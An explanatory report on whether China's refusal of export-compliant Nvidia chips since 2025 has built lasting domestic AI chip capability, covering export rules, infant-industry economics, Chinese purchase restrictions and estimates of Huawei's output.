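# Whether refusing export-compliant foreign chips speeds up a country's own AI hardware

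## The question, the chips and the argument for shutting out imports

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used ones, and since 2022 the United States has restricted which of them companies may sell to China. Since 2025 China has imposed its own limits on chips that the United States would allow it to buy, partly to help its domestic chipmakers. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, the argument goes, they will have to buy from Huawei and other domestic makers, which should improve sooner because they will have more customers and more practice. Whether this happens matters for AI policy as well as for trade, because a government that hopes to steer AI development by controlling the supply of chips has less influence once other countries make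 good ones themselves.

The combined effect of the two governments' policies is most visible in the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip from 2024. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November 2026, waiting to enter mainland China. The United States had approved sales to ten Chinese firms. Buyers were clearly eager, since the asking price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. But Chinese regulators had let several large internet companies take only about 10,000 chips each, and had approved nothing on a large scale. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached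 the mainland or Hong Kong, so most of the chips waiting in Hong Kong had probably arrived in under four months.

### Denial, refusal and what refusal adds

Either the exporting government or China's own can keep a chip out of China. *Denial* means the exporting state withholds a product. *Refusal* means the importing state blocks, rations or discourages a product it could legally buy. Much of what China does with the H200 is rationing. In July, *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cited analysts who saw the limited permissions as temporary relief for companies short of training chips, with self-sufficiency still the aim.

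US denial of chips and Chinese refusal of them have much the same effect on a Chinese chipmaker, since either keeps a rival's product off the market. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from a Washington think tank on technology policy, concludes that by withholding chips, the United States had been giving China the protected market that China wanted. When Washington relented on one chip in 2025, Chinese regulators restored that protection themselves.

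US export controls cover chipmaking equipment as well as chips, so they shelter Chinese chipmakers from competition but also deprive them of tools. A government that refuses foreign chips, by contrast, can turn away finished processors and still import the machines and memory its own manufacturers need. It also controls how long the refusal lasts. A trade deal may end a US ban next month, so a company cannot rely on the ban when deciding whether to build a factory that will take years to pay off.

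The growth of China's chip industry since 2022 is, on its own, poor evidence that refusal works, because the industry has had denial, a domestic AI boom and large subsidies over the same period. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's survey of the Chinese debate for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the subsidies may reach $70 billion. The question is the *added effect of refusal*, meaning the domestic capability that denial, subsidy and ordinary demand would not have produced alone. The comparison is with an imaginary China that faces the same US controls, spends the same subsidies and wants the same amount of computing, but lets its companies buy whatever the United States will license.

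If China had allowed the imports, it might have bought a great many chips. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated in IFP (2026) that US rules could allow exports of up to one million chips, with about four times the computing power of everything China could manufacture that year. Actual sales might have fallen well short of that limit. Still, refusing that many chips would open a large market to domestic makers if they can fill the gap, and would be a large loss for Chinese AI companies if they can't.

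IFP's earlier report, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), firmly concluded that refusing the chips would be a loss for China. Chinese factories could not make enough chips to meet demand, so American chips would add to China's supply and displace hardly any domestic production. If that is right, refusing them wins Chinese chipmakers few extra sales. Wang and Delach found the opposite view in Chinese state media and commentary close to policymakers, which held that imports would crowd out domestic chips just when their makers need scale, experience in the field and feedback from users. Much of this disagreement is about whether demand limits Chinese production. Refusal can help Chinese makers if they have chips they cannot sell, or would build capacity faster if they were sure of buyers. It does very little for output if they already sell all they can make and cannot expand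 because they lack machines or memory.

Wang and Delach also report two reasons for refusal that apply even if it does not help the chip industry. One is the suspicion that Nvidia's chips contain "backdoors", which Nvidia denies. The other is the fear of depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off at will. A government might sensibly refuse on those grounds even if it gained no capability, so the policy's persistence does not show that the industrial argument for it is sound.

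### Which chips China may legally buy

An *export-compliant chip* is a foreign chip that can legally be sold to a given country, either because its maker reduced its performance to meet the export rules or because the exporting government granted a licence. The two kinds are very different products for a country to refuse.

The first export-compliant chips were cut-down versions of barred ones. In October 2022 the United States barred chips that exceeded both of two limits, one on the speed of their links to other chips and one on a measure called total processing performance (TPP). *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) defines TPP as, in effect, the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on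 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, compared with the 2022 limit of 4,800. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, near-copies of its barred chips with slower links, and in 2023 the United States barred those too. Nvidia then introduced the H20, a much weaker chip from the same design family as the H200, known as Hopper. *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the H20 a degraded H200 and puts the H200's processing power at more than six times the H20's.

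Chips designed to comply with export rules can still be blocked. The H20 was one such chip, but the Trump administration halted its export without warning in April 2025, then allowed it again by August. Wang and Delach treat that episode as the clearest source of Chinese wariness about the H200.

The RTX Pro 6000D is also a cut-down chip, but Nvidia weakened a different part of it. It uses the newer Blackwell design with ordinary graphics memory, whose speed Tom's Hardware's *Why nobody is buying Nvidia 6000D in China* puts at around 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under the export limit of 1,400. China's internet regulator still reportedly barred large companies from buying it, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Blocks NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000D*.

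The H200 is an older, full-strength chip that became export-compliant because the United States loosened its export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the office that runs US export controls, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. The US government also takes a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia's best Blackwell chip, the B300, remains off limits.

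Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that allowing H200 sales narrowed the gap between the best chip available in the United States and the best one exportable to China from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold, measured by TPP. These figures compare theoretical peak speeds and leave out memory, but they give a fair idea of how much more China gives up by refusing an H200 than by refusing an H20. In late 2025 IFP estimated that the H200 had about a third more processing power than the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time. Combined with the Council on Foreign Relations' ratio, that estimate implies that the 910C already had more than four times the raw processing power of an H20, whose attractions were its memory and Nvidia's software. The H200 is better than the 910C in processing power, memory and software, and as of November 2026 AsiaOne still described it as having capabilities that Chinese alternatives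 lacked.

Chinese companies have shown no wish to refuse export-compliant foreign chips. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three companies ordered more than three million units of a weaker compliant card, the RTX PRO 5500, worth over $35 billion at list price. Customers may well have padded their orders because Nvidia warned partners that they might get a tenth of what they asked for, or less, but demand is clearly strong even after a heavy discount for padding.

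### What it takes to make an AI chip

An AI chip starts as a design that lays out many small computing units, which multiply large tables of numbers in parallel. A *foundry*, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, then makes the chip in silicon. TSMC in Taiwan does this for Nvidia, and SMIC in China does it for Huawei. The foundry's most critical tools are its lithography machines, which project a pattern through a mask onto a silicon wafer repeatedly to form a grid of chips. Finer patterns fit more computing into the same area. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced of these machines. The mask also limits how large one piece of silicon, or die, can be. Nvidia's designs grew until they were close to that limit, and with Blackwell the company began joining dies together.

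Leading AI chips carry *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which is stacked in layers and placed right beside the processor, because a fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. The H200 has six of these stacks around one processor die. Graphics memory is cheaper and slower, which is why it is used in compliant chips. As a rough guide from IFP, processing power usually limits training a model, while memory speed usually limits *inference*, which means running a trained model.

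Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into a single module, with thousands of tiny connections between them. It is a specialised business. One way to build a chip that can legally be sold to China is to avoid this step. HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions* described a planned chip that would use graphics memory instead of HBM and do without TSMC's advanced packaging. Its reported price was $6,500 to $8,000, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for an H20.

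The last ingredient is the *software stack*, the tools and libraries for programming the chip. Nvidia's is called CUDA and Huawei's is called CANN. Developers have spent years building on CUDA, and moving that work to another stack takes time and money. IFP describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, especially across large clusters of chips, so the gap between the two companies is wider in practice than on a specification sheet.

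A ban on foreign processors raises demand for all of these things without supplying any of them. The result depends on the *binding constraint*, the input or condition that currently limits output. Adding more of anything else doesn't increase output. Suppose a company can get enough HBM for 500,000 chips a year and already has buyers for all 500,000. Another 200,000 orders will lengthen its waiting list and may raise its prices and profits, which could eventually pay for new memory plants, but the company will still ship 500,000 chips this year.

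Software is a partial exception. It improves with use, and an engineer at a leading AI company who has to make Huawei's chips work may find and fix more faults than a dozen customers who could have gone back to Nvidia. Refusal might therefore improve Huawei's CANN software even in a year when it doesn't increase the number of chips. People on both sides of the trade seem to hold a similar view. According to Wang and Delach, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, defended H200 sales partly because they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American software. A statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security likewise said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Chinese opponents of the purchases accept that reasoning and conclude that China should not buy the chips. *Nvidia H200 Chip China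 Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that Sacks was soon complaining that China was "rejecting" the H200.

### Learning by making

Import substitution is the policy of replacing imports with domestic products through tariffs, quotas, bans or procurement rules. An old justification for it is the *infant-industry argument*, which Alexander Hamilton in the United States and Friedrich List in Germany developed in its early form. A new industry has high costs because it lacks experience, and it cannot get experience because established foreign rivals undersell it. Temporary protection gives it a chance to learn, and is worthwhile if producers become competitive through experience they could not otherwise have gained.

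Economists often describe the gain from experience with a learning curve:

c(Q) = c₁ × Q^(−b)

Here Q is cumulative output, the number of units the firm has ever made; c(Q) is the cost of the next unit; c₁ is the cost of the first; and b measures how steeply cost falls as Q grows. The *learning rate*, 1 − 2^(−b), is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. A learning rate of 20%, close to what economists have measured for memory chips, corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

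The effect of refusal on unit cost depends on how much it raises the firm's cumulative output. Unit cost with refusal, divided by unit cost without it, equals the corresponding ratio of cumulative outputs raised to the power −b. If refusal doubles cumulative output, unit cost is 20% lower. If it adds only 10%, the saving is 1 − 1.1^(−0.32), or about 3%. Halving unit cost would take more than eight times the output. If the firm would have sold everything it could make anyway, refusal adds no output and saves nothing, however steep the curve.

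The formula also favours newer firms, because a firm that has made 10,000 chips needs only 10,000 more for its next doubling, while one that has made two million needs another two million. A protected market should therefore help a chipmaker most when it has made few chips, provided it can produce them at all.

The Napoleonic Wars provide at least one good test of whether protection from imports can get an industry started. A blockade cut France off from British cotton goods, but smugglers could still bring them in, at much higher cost in some regions than in others. According to the American Economic Association (2017), the economist Réka Juhász compared French regions before and after the blockade. Cotton spinning had been small and scattered, with its largest concentration in the south, but it shifted markedly to the north, where the blockade gave the most protection. Regions were protected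 because of wartime geography, not because they had lobbied for it, which makes the evidence stronger. But the study compares regions with each other, so it doesn't show whether France as a whole gained more than its cloth buyers lost. Cotton spinning was also easier to set up than a modern chip factory.

### When protection pays, and how it goes wrong

In 1848, John Stuart Mill set the first careful conditions for the infant-industry argument. Protection had to be temporary, and the industry had to become able to survive without it. Later in the century, Charles Francis Bastable added a stricter condition. As the economist Arvind Panagariya explains in The 1991 Project's *Arvind Panagariya and Shruti Rajagopalan Talking Trade*, the industry's eventual gains must outweigh what the country lost in the meantime.

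Mill's argument also requires the learning to spread beyond the firm that pays for it. A company that keeps all the benefit of its own experience has reason to sell at a loss for a few years and recover the money later, without help. The case for state intervention rests on engineers who change jobs, suppliers who learn from one customer and serve another, and software fixes that every user shares. All of that plausibly happens in Chinese chipmaking. But a company as large as Huawei can finance much of its own learning, and to that extent it has less need for China to refuse foreign chips.

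Melitz (2005), in *When and how should infant industries be protected?*, turned Mill's and Bastable's conditions into a calculation. In this model cost falls with cumulative output until it reaches a floor, c*, after Q* units, and then stops. The price of getting there is the extra cost of every unit made along the way:

F = ∫₀^Q* [c(Q) − c*] dQ

Let W₁ be the yearly benefit to the country once the industry has matured, and W₀ the yearly benefit if the country simply imports. Ignoring discounting, a well-designed subsidy pays off over T years when T × (W₁ − W₀) is greater than F. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip initially costs $4,000 more than its eventual floor, and that this excess falls in a straight line to zero over one million chips. F is then half of $4,000 times one million, or $2 billion. If the same learning takes two million chips, F is $4 billion for the same end result.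 Slow learning can therefore make protection not worthwhile even when the industry would end up very cheap.

In Melitz's model, domestic producers that can sell something without protection learn anyway, and policy only changes how fast. Chinese chipmakers are already in that position because the US denies China the best chips. Melitz also finds that protection is never worthwhile when the mature domestic product costs the same as the foreign one and is a close substitute for it, because the country has spent money learning to make what it could have bought. This result assumes that the foreign product stays on sale at a steady price, which the Chinese government does not expect after the H20 affair. Much of the economic case for refusal therefore depends on how likely a future cut-off is and how much damage it would do.

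Melitz agrees with the usual view that subsidies are better than import barriers, because they help the producer without raising the price of the foreign product. If subsidies are unavailable and policy is hard to adjust, a quota works better than a tariff. A fixed quota protects less as domestic costs fall and buyers lose interest in imports, while a fixed tariff stays just as high until the government repeals it. A ban is a quota of zero, and it continues to restrict buyers for as long as any of them would prefer a foreign product.

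Protection can fail for reasons that learning curves leave out. The curves treat improvement as an automatic result of experience, but firms also improve because rivals will take their customers if they don't. A manufacturer shielded from rivals may go on for years selling a mediocre product to customers who have no alternative. For AI chips, those customers are mostly other businesses. Expensive or unreliable chips mean slower training, costlier services and fewer experiments for Chinese AI companies, which also compete abroad. The tripled price of H200 servers gives some idea of the strain, although US limits on supply also contributed to it. Once a chipmaker's profits depend on a ban, lobbying to keep the ban may be a better use of its money than research, so a measure meant to last five years can easily last twenty.

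### What would count as lasting capability

A protected industry nearly always produces something, so output alone proves little. *Lasting capability* has to pass three tests.

The gap between domestic chips and the world's best must narrow, so domestic chips have to improve faster than the leaders' chips do. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's top data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers doubled about every 1.43 years. If a domestic maker doubled the speed of its chips every two years, they would be four times as fast after four years. Nvidia's would be about seven times as fast at that rate, so the domestic maker would have fallen further behind.

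The industry must also survive once protection ends, which is Mill's condition. The clearest evidence on whether it can comes from countries that have opened their markets. Where imports are still restricted, export sales are reasonable substitute evidence, since foreign customers don't have to buy the industry's products.

Finally, the industry must be able to keep producing if foreign inputs are cut off. Economists since Mill have mostly not required this, and in ordinary trade it would make little sense, because a carmaker can sensibly buy good foreign gearboxes. The requirement matters for AI chips because one of the stated purposes of refusing foreign chips is to escape a foreign chokepoint. A processor designed in China but dependent on imported memory or lithography machines only moves that chokepoint further up the supply chain.

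None of these tests measures the cost of shutting out imports. An industry could pass all three and still fail Bastable's condition if the AI companies that went without foreign chips lost more than the chipmakers ever gained.

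## What China has refused and what it has let in, 2025 to 2026

China has published no general ban on foreign AI chips. Officials have mostly given their instructions in private, to technology companies, customs agents and data-centre builders, and journalists have pieced the policy together from anonymous accounts. The order of events is fairly clear, but the quantities and the exact wording of the instructions are much less certain.

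### Discouraging the H20 and blocking the RTX Pro 6000D

The H20 was the first chip China turned away after the United States had agreed to allow its sale. Washington resumed licensing in July 2025. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and in August Bloomberg reported that officials were urging companies to avoid it, particularly for government work. According to Fortune (2025), a few of Nvidia's Chinese customers had American licences by then, but Nvidia had recorded no H20 sales to China in its latest quarter.

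That zero is weak evidence about Chinese policy, because the quarter ended in late July, when licences had been available for about two weeks. The American terms were also unsettled, since the Trump administration wanted 15% of the proceeds but had not written the requirement into a regulation. The following quarter is better evidence. On Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Colette Kress, then the company's finance chief, said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized". She attributed this to geopolitics and growing competition in China. If she was right about the competition, some buyers would have passed over the H20 without any official pressure.

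The regulator went further in September 2025, when, according to the Financial Times, it told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. The Financial Times reported that several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the cards, but Tom's Hardware reported that almost nobody was buying them. The order may therefore have blocked fewer sales than its severity suggests. In October, according to the Financial Times, customs officers at major ports began checking chip shipments more strictly to make sure that companies had stopped buying Nvidia's China-specific products.

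A broader rule followed in November, when Reuters reported that new data centres receiving any state money had to use domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The rule covered every foreign supplier, including Nvidia's American rivals, but did not apply to data centres funded entirely by private companies.

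### A customs block, then small quantities of the H200

President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales. In mid-January 2026, the same week the Commerce Department published its new licensing rule, Reuters reported that Chinese customs authorities had told customs agents the chip could not enter the country. Officials also called technology companies to meetings and told them to buy H200s only when necessary. Later that month, Reuters reported that China had provisionally cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy some H200s, but hardly any chips followed.

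The United States was approving sales in large numbers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records released by a House of Representatives committee, which list licences granted between December 2025 and May 2026 for Nvidia and AMD chips. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". China was probably not responsible for all of the delay, because an H200 made in Taiwan has to go to the United States for testing and taxation before it can be shipped to China. Still, by May, when Reuters reported that ten Chinese companies had American approval to buy, a lack of US permission was no longer the main obstacle.

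China began to relax its restrictions in July. AsiaOne relays a report in The Information, a technology publication, that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the obvious place to put them, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* says it cannot supply the power to run them. By November, several large internet companies each had about 10,000 chips on the mainland, roughly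 a tenth of the licensed maximum. The 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong at that point therefore probably included many that their owners had no permission to bring to the mainland, as well as some that were only waiting for paperwork.

In the most recent change, Nvidia stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, according to a 17 November statement by Kress, interim chief executive since Jensen Huang's resignation. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In August, Nvidia had forecast $108 billion in total revenue, assuming no data-centre computing sales to China.

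The $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. That would be $4,000 a chip, less than half the reported price of the much weaker H20. Even at $10,000 each, which is surely too low for an H200, the quarter's sales would account for only 240,000 chips. Some of the remaining chips may have arrived after the quarter closed, or Nvidia may not yet have booked them as sales to China. Reuters's two anonymous sources may also have overestimated the number of chips.

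Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Chinese refusal could be the cause, since a supplier has little reason to send more chips to a warehouse when its customers cannot take the ones already there. The cause could equally be American, since CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) describes heightened scrutiny of Nvidia's business in China. It is therefore unclear whether the lack of new H200 shipments since mid-November counts as Chinese refusal, American denial or a commercial decision by Nvidia.

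### The RTX Pro 5500 and a partial reversal

China has been more willing to let in a weaker product. In September 2026, a year after the regulator told companies to drop the RTX Pro 6000D, Chinese officials reportedly signalled that they would approve purchases of the RTX Pro 5500. Nvidia designs this card for professional workstations rather than for the large clusters in which companies train leading models. In October, it became public that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of the cards at about $11,400 each. BNN Bloomberg put orders from all Chinese customers at more than six million.

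Nvidia cannot make nearly that many cards. One person told Reuters that it could produce at most three million for the whole world in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reported the company's complaint about the restrictions that had pushed its customers towards such cards. The outlook worsened in November. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) reported that Chinese companies expected only tens of thousands of cards by early 2027, which would fill about 1% of their orders in four months. At that rate, a full year of deliveries would fill only 3%. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* also attributes the shortfall to supply.

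Nvidia's production limits how many RTX Pro 5500s reach China, and Chinese policy currently makes little difference to that number. H200 imports were limited by permission to import, at least until Nvidia stopped shipping the chip.

### How the restrictions work

China has most often used purchase guidance, in which officials call in companies and tell them what to buy or avoid. Guidance is quick to issue and easy to withdraw, and because it is unpublished, the government does not have to defend it to trading partners or admit when it changes its mind. It works well on a few large companies that need official goodwill, but less well on small firms and resellers that officials did not call in.

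Customs checks also reach those buyers, because an officer can stop a shipment regardless of who ordered it. But the checks can also be evaded, and three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had entered through intermediaries and indirect routes. Inspections also help the authorities enforce import permissions, because officers can count what a company brings in against its quota.

The permissions granted since July are in effect company-by-company quotas, with conditions on where the chips are located and how they are used. The location condition is why companies hold some chips outside the mainland. On use, officials have let companies buy H200s for training but want them to favour Chinese processors for inference. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, so a fault in the chips or their software can delay the whole job. Inference is easier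 to divide among smaller groups of machines, and a company can move one service at a time to domestic hardware. The policy therefore allows foreign chips for the work where Chinese ones are weakest, and reserves for Chinese makers a market that grows as more people use AI.

The split between training and inference is hard to enforce because an H200 can do both, and its fast memory makes it very good at inference. A company that finishes a training run early has a strong incentive to use its idle chips to serve customers, and officials would need access to its records to notice.

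The government could also make imports conditional on domestic purchases. In December 2025 Reuters reported that officials were considering a rule under which a company would have to buy a certain ratio of Chinese chips with each H200. No report has established that this became a general requirement, but it would have worked much like a tax. Suppose a company must buy *r* domestic chips for every H200, and each domestic chip costs *d* dollars more than it is worth to the company. An H200 with a price of *p* then costs it

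p + r × d

If *r* is 2 and *d* is $3,000 (both invented figures), the rule adds $6,000 to the cost of an H200, and that money goes to Chinese chipmakers instead of the treasury. If the company already wanted the domestic chips, *d* is zero and the rule changes nothing. Unlike a customs block, such a rule would give domestic makers customers while still letting AI companies buy the better chip.

### Why China might want to ration chips

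In public, officials have mainly talked about security. When the internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025, it cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its products contained such functions. The security concern is consistent with the rule on state-funded data centres and the advice against using H20s for government work, but it fits the later permissions less well. A government convinced that Washington could switch off H200s would be unlikely to choose ByteDance and DeepSeek, two of the country's most important AI developers, to receive them.

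Fear of depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off explains more of the pattern, and Reuters gives it as the reason for Beijing's reluctance over the H200. This fear is a reason to limit the number of imported chips and keep domestic alternatives in use, but it doesn't require refusing every chip. It is also a second reason for the division between training and inference, because losing training chips would delay a company's next model, while losing inference chips could leave it unable to serve its existing customers.

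There is also fairly direct evidence that regulators were protecting domestic chipmakers. The Financial Times reported that before they blocked the RTX Pro 6000D, they asked Chinese companies how their own chips compared with the products Nvidia could still sell to China, and concluded that the Chinese chips were as good or better. If regulators had been worried only about hidden functions in the Nvidia card, the speed of Huawei's chips would not have mattered. The comparison isn't conclusive, however, because a government that feared dependence would also want to know whether it had an adequate substitute before giving up the foreign product.

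Neither explanation easily accounts for the permission to buy RTX Pro 5500s, since a less powerful card seems like the kind of import that domestic chips should replace. The most likely reason is that Chinese chipmakers could not meet demand, so keeping the card out would have hurt AI companies without bringing those chipmakers much business. Feng's analysts explained the H200 permissions similarly.

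Bargaining may have played a part too. The H200 arrangement came out of trade negotiations, and rushing to buy the chips would have shown how much China needed them. China also had more valuable things to ask for. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which would directly help China's own chipmakers. By holding back from buying finished processors, Beijing could make them look like a poor concession. This explanation is plausible, but no published report ties a particular H200 decision to a particular demand in the talks.

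How long refusal will last depends on which of these motives is behind it. Protection for an infant industry should continue until the industry can compete. Refusal used as a bargaining position can end at a summit, and if China is rationing imports to relieve a shortage, it will allow more whenever the shortage gets worse. The Chinese government may control how long refusal lasts, but it blocked the H200 in January 2026 and was allowing limited purchases by July, so a domestic manufacturer could not have counted on even seven months of complete protection from that chip.

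### What the buyers' behaviour shows

Chinese companies have wanted more Nvidia chips than they could get, but it is hard to tell how many more. The RTX Pro 5500 orders are a poor measure of the demand that refusal blocks, because China was willing to approve those purchases. The H200s in Hong Kong are a somewhat better measure, because someone got them through American licensing and as far as the border, presumably expecting mainland companies to use them.

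The price of an H200 server on China's unofficial market tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan by the end of October 2026. This is also useful evidence, because buyers actually pay that price. A year earlier the United States still barred the H200 from China, so even the lower price was for contraband. The price rose even though the United States had since loosened its policy on the chip. Stricter enforcement against smuggling may account for some of the rise. The rest must come largely from growing demand for AI computing, which licensed chips couldn't meet because China restricted their import. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which remain under US control, cost more than 20 million yuan.

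High prices and large orders do not prove that buyers would choose Nvidia over Huawei if both were plentiful, because a company that cannot get enough chips will order from every supplier. But officials would not have needed meetings, customs checks and conditions on use if buyers had been indifferent between foreign and domestic chips.

Buyers in China who cannot import H200s may pay a smuggler, wait, make do with less computing or rent Nvidia chips in a data centre abroad, instead of ordering Chinese chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported in November that the United States has begun to close off the rental option with new rules on remote access. Where Chinese companies could still rent foreign chips, blocking imports moved some of their computing overseas and left domestic chipmakers with that much less business.

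China has therefore been rationing foreign AI chips rather than banning them. The limit on the H200 was very tight. Even if every permission reported in July had led to a delivery, fewer than 200,000 chips would have entered, less than a quarter of the 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that the United States had licensed by May. By November the companies had far fewer than 200,000. Refusal thus gave domestic makers substantial protection in only part of the market, and most of that protection dates from 2026, when the United States began licensing a chip that Chinese companies badly wanted.

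## Whether refusal has raised China's output of AI chips

### A bigger share of the market

Chinese companies now probably make most of the AI chips sold in China. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts Nvidia's share of that market at about 90% before US export controls, and Jensen Huang put it at 50% in May 2025. In July 2026, Li reported that domestic makers' share had passed 50% (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, 2026). In September, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that Huawei's Ascend chips alone had probably overtaken Nvidia in China. He based this on the sales Huawei could count and conceded that Nvidia's share is hard to measure, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网, *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达*, 2026).

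Forecasts are higher. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, projects roughly 60% for Huawei by the end of 2026. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects Huawei and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, to dominate the market for AI servers. Tom's Hardware reports the highest forecast, 90% of the domestic market for Chinese accelerators, in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

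All of these shares could rise without China making one more chip. If domestic makers and importers each sell a million chips, the domestic share is 50%. If imports then fall to 200,000 and domestic output stays the same, the share rises to 83%. Nvidia's official sales to China have fallen in a similar way. In the quarter that ended in late July 2026, licensed H200s brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Nvidia's November forecast again included no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

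Revenue is a somewhat better guide because it doesn't depend on what importers sell, but it reflects price as well as quantity. Hart reports that Biren, one of the smaller Chinese designers, took in $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, up nearly 2,000% from less than $10 million a year before. At about $12,000 each, the price of one of Huawei's cheaper cards, that revenue would equal about 15,000 cards.

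### Where Huawei's 1.5 million chips come from

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises a model of Huawei's production that Epoch AI, a research group, published in September 2026. The model's median estimate is that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026.

To get the 2026 figure, Epoch AI estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source, worked out which Ascend chip could use it, and divided by the amount each chip needs. It then converted the chips into *H100-equivalents* by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a chip first shipped in 2022, using the same number format. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so a 950 counts as about half an H100. The older 910C counts as about three-quarters.

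| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, possibly Chinese | about 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | about 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | about 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | about 40,000 |

The last column shows Epoch AI's unit counts converted at those rates. The total, about 867,000, is close to Epoch AI's median of 880,000. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or up to 6% at the extremes of the model's uncertainty.

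A third of the AI chips in China's output, accounting for over 40% of its computing power, depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory. Much of that memory comes from a stockpile of about 13 million stacks that Chinese firms built up in late 2024, just before the United States restricted sales. Huawei also obtained processor dies from TSMC through a shell company. A teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had therefore secured much of what it needed for 2025 and part of 2026 before China refused any H20s, so refusal can't explain the chips made from those supplies.

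The increase in the number of chips also overstates the growth in computing power. The number rises by almost 90% from 2025 to 2026. If all 800,000 chips in 2025 were 910Cs, they equalled about 610,000 H100s in computing power, and the 2026 total is only 45% higher. If around 190,000 of the 2025 chips were weaker 910Bs, the growth in computing power is closer to 65%.

Some of Epoch AI's inputs are uncertain. It inferred the flow of smuggled memory from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, and calls the result speculative. The 750,000 figure for the 950PR comes from a press report about Huawei's plans, and Xu said in September that the volume on the market was still small. Xu also expected the 950DT to ship in quantity only at the end of the year or early in 2027. If all 320,000 of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate shipped in 2027 instead, the 2026 total would fall to 1.18 million.

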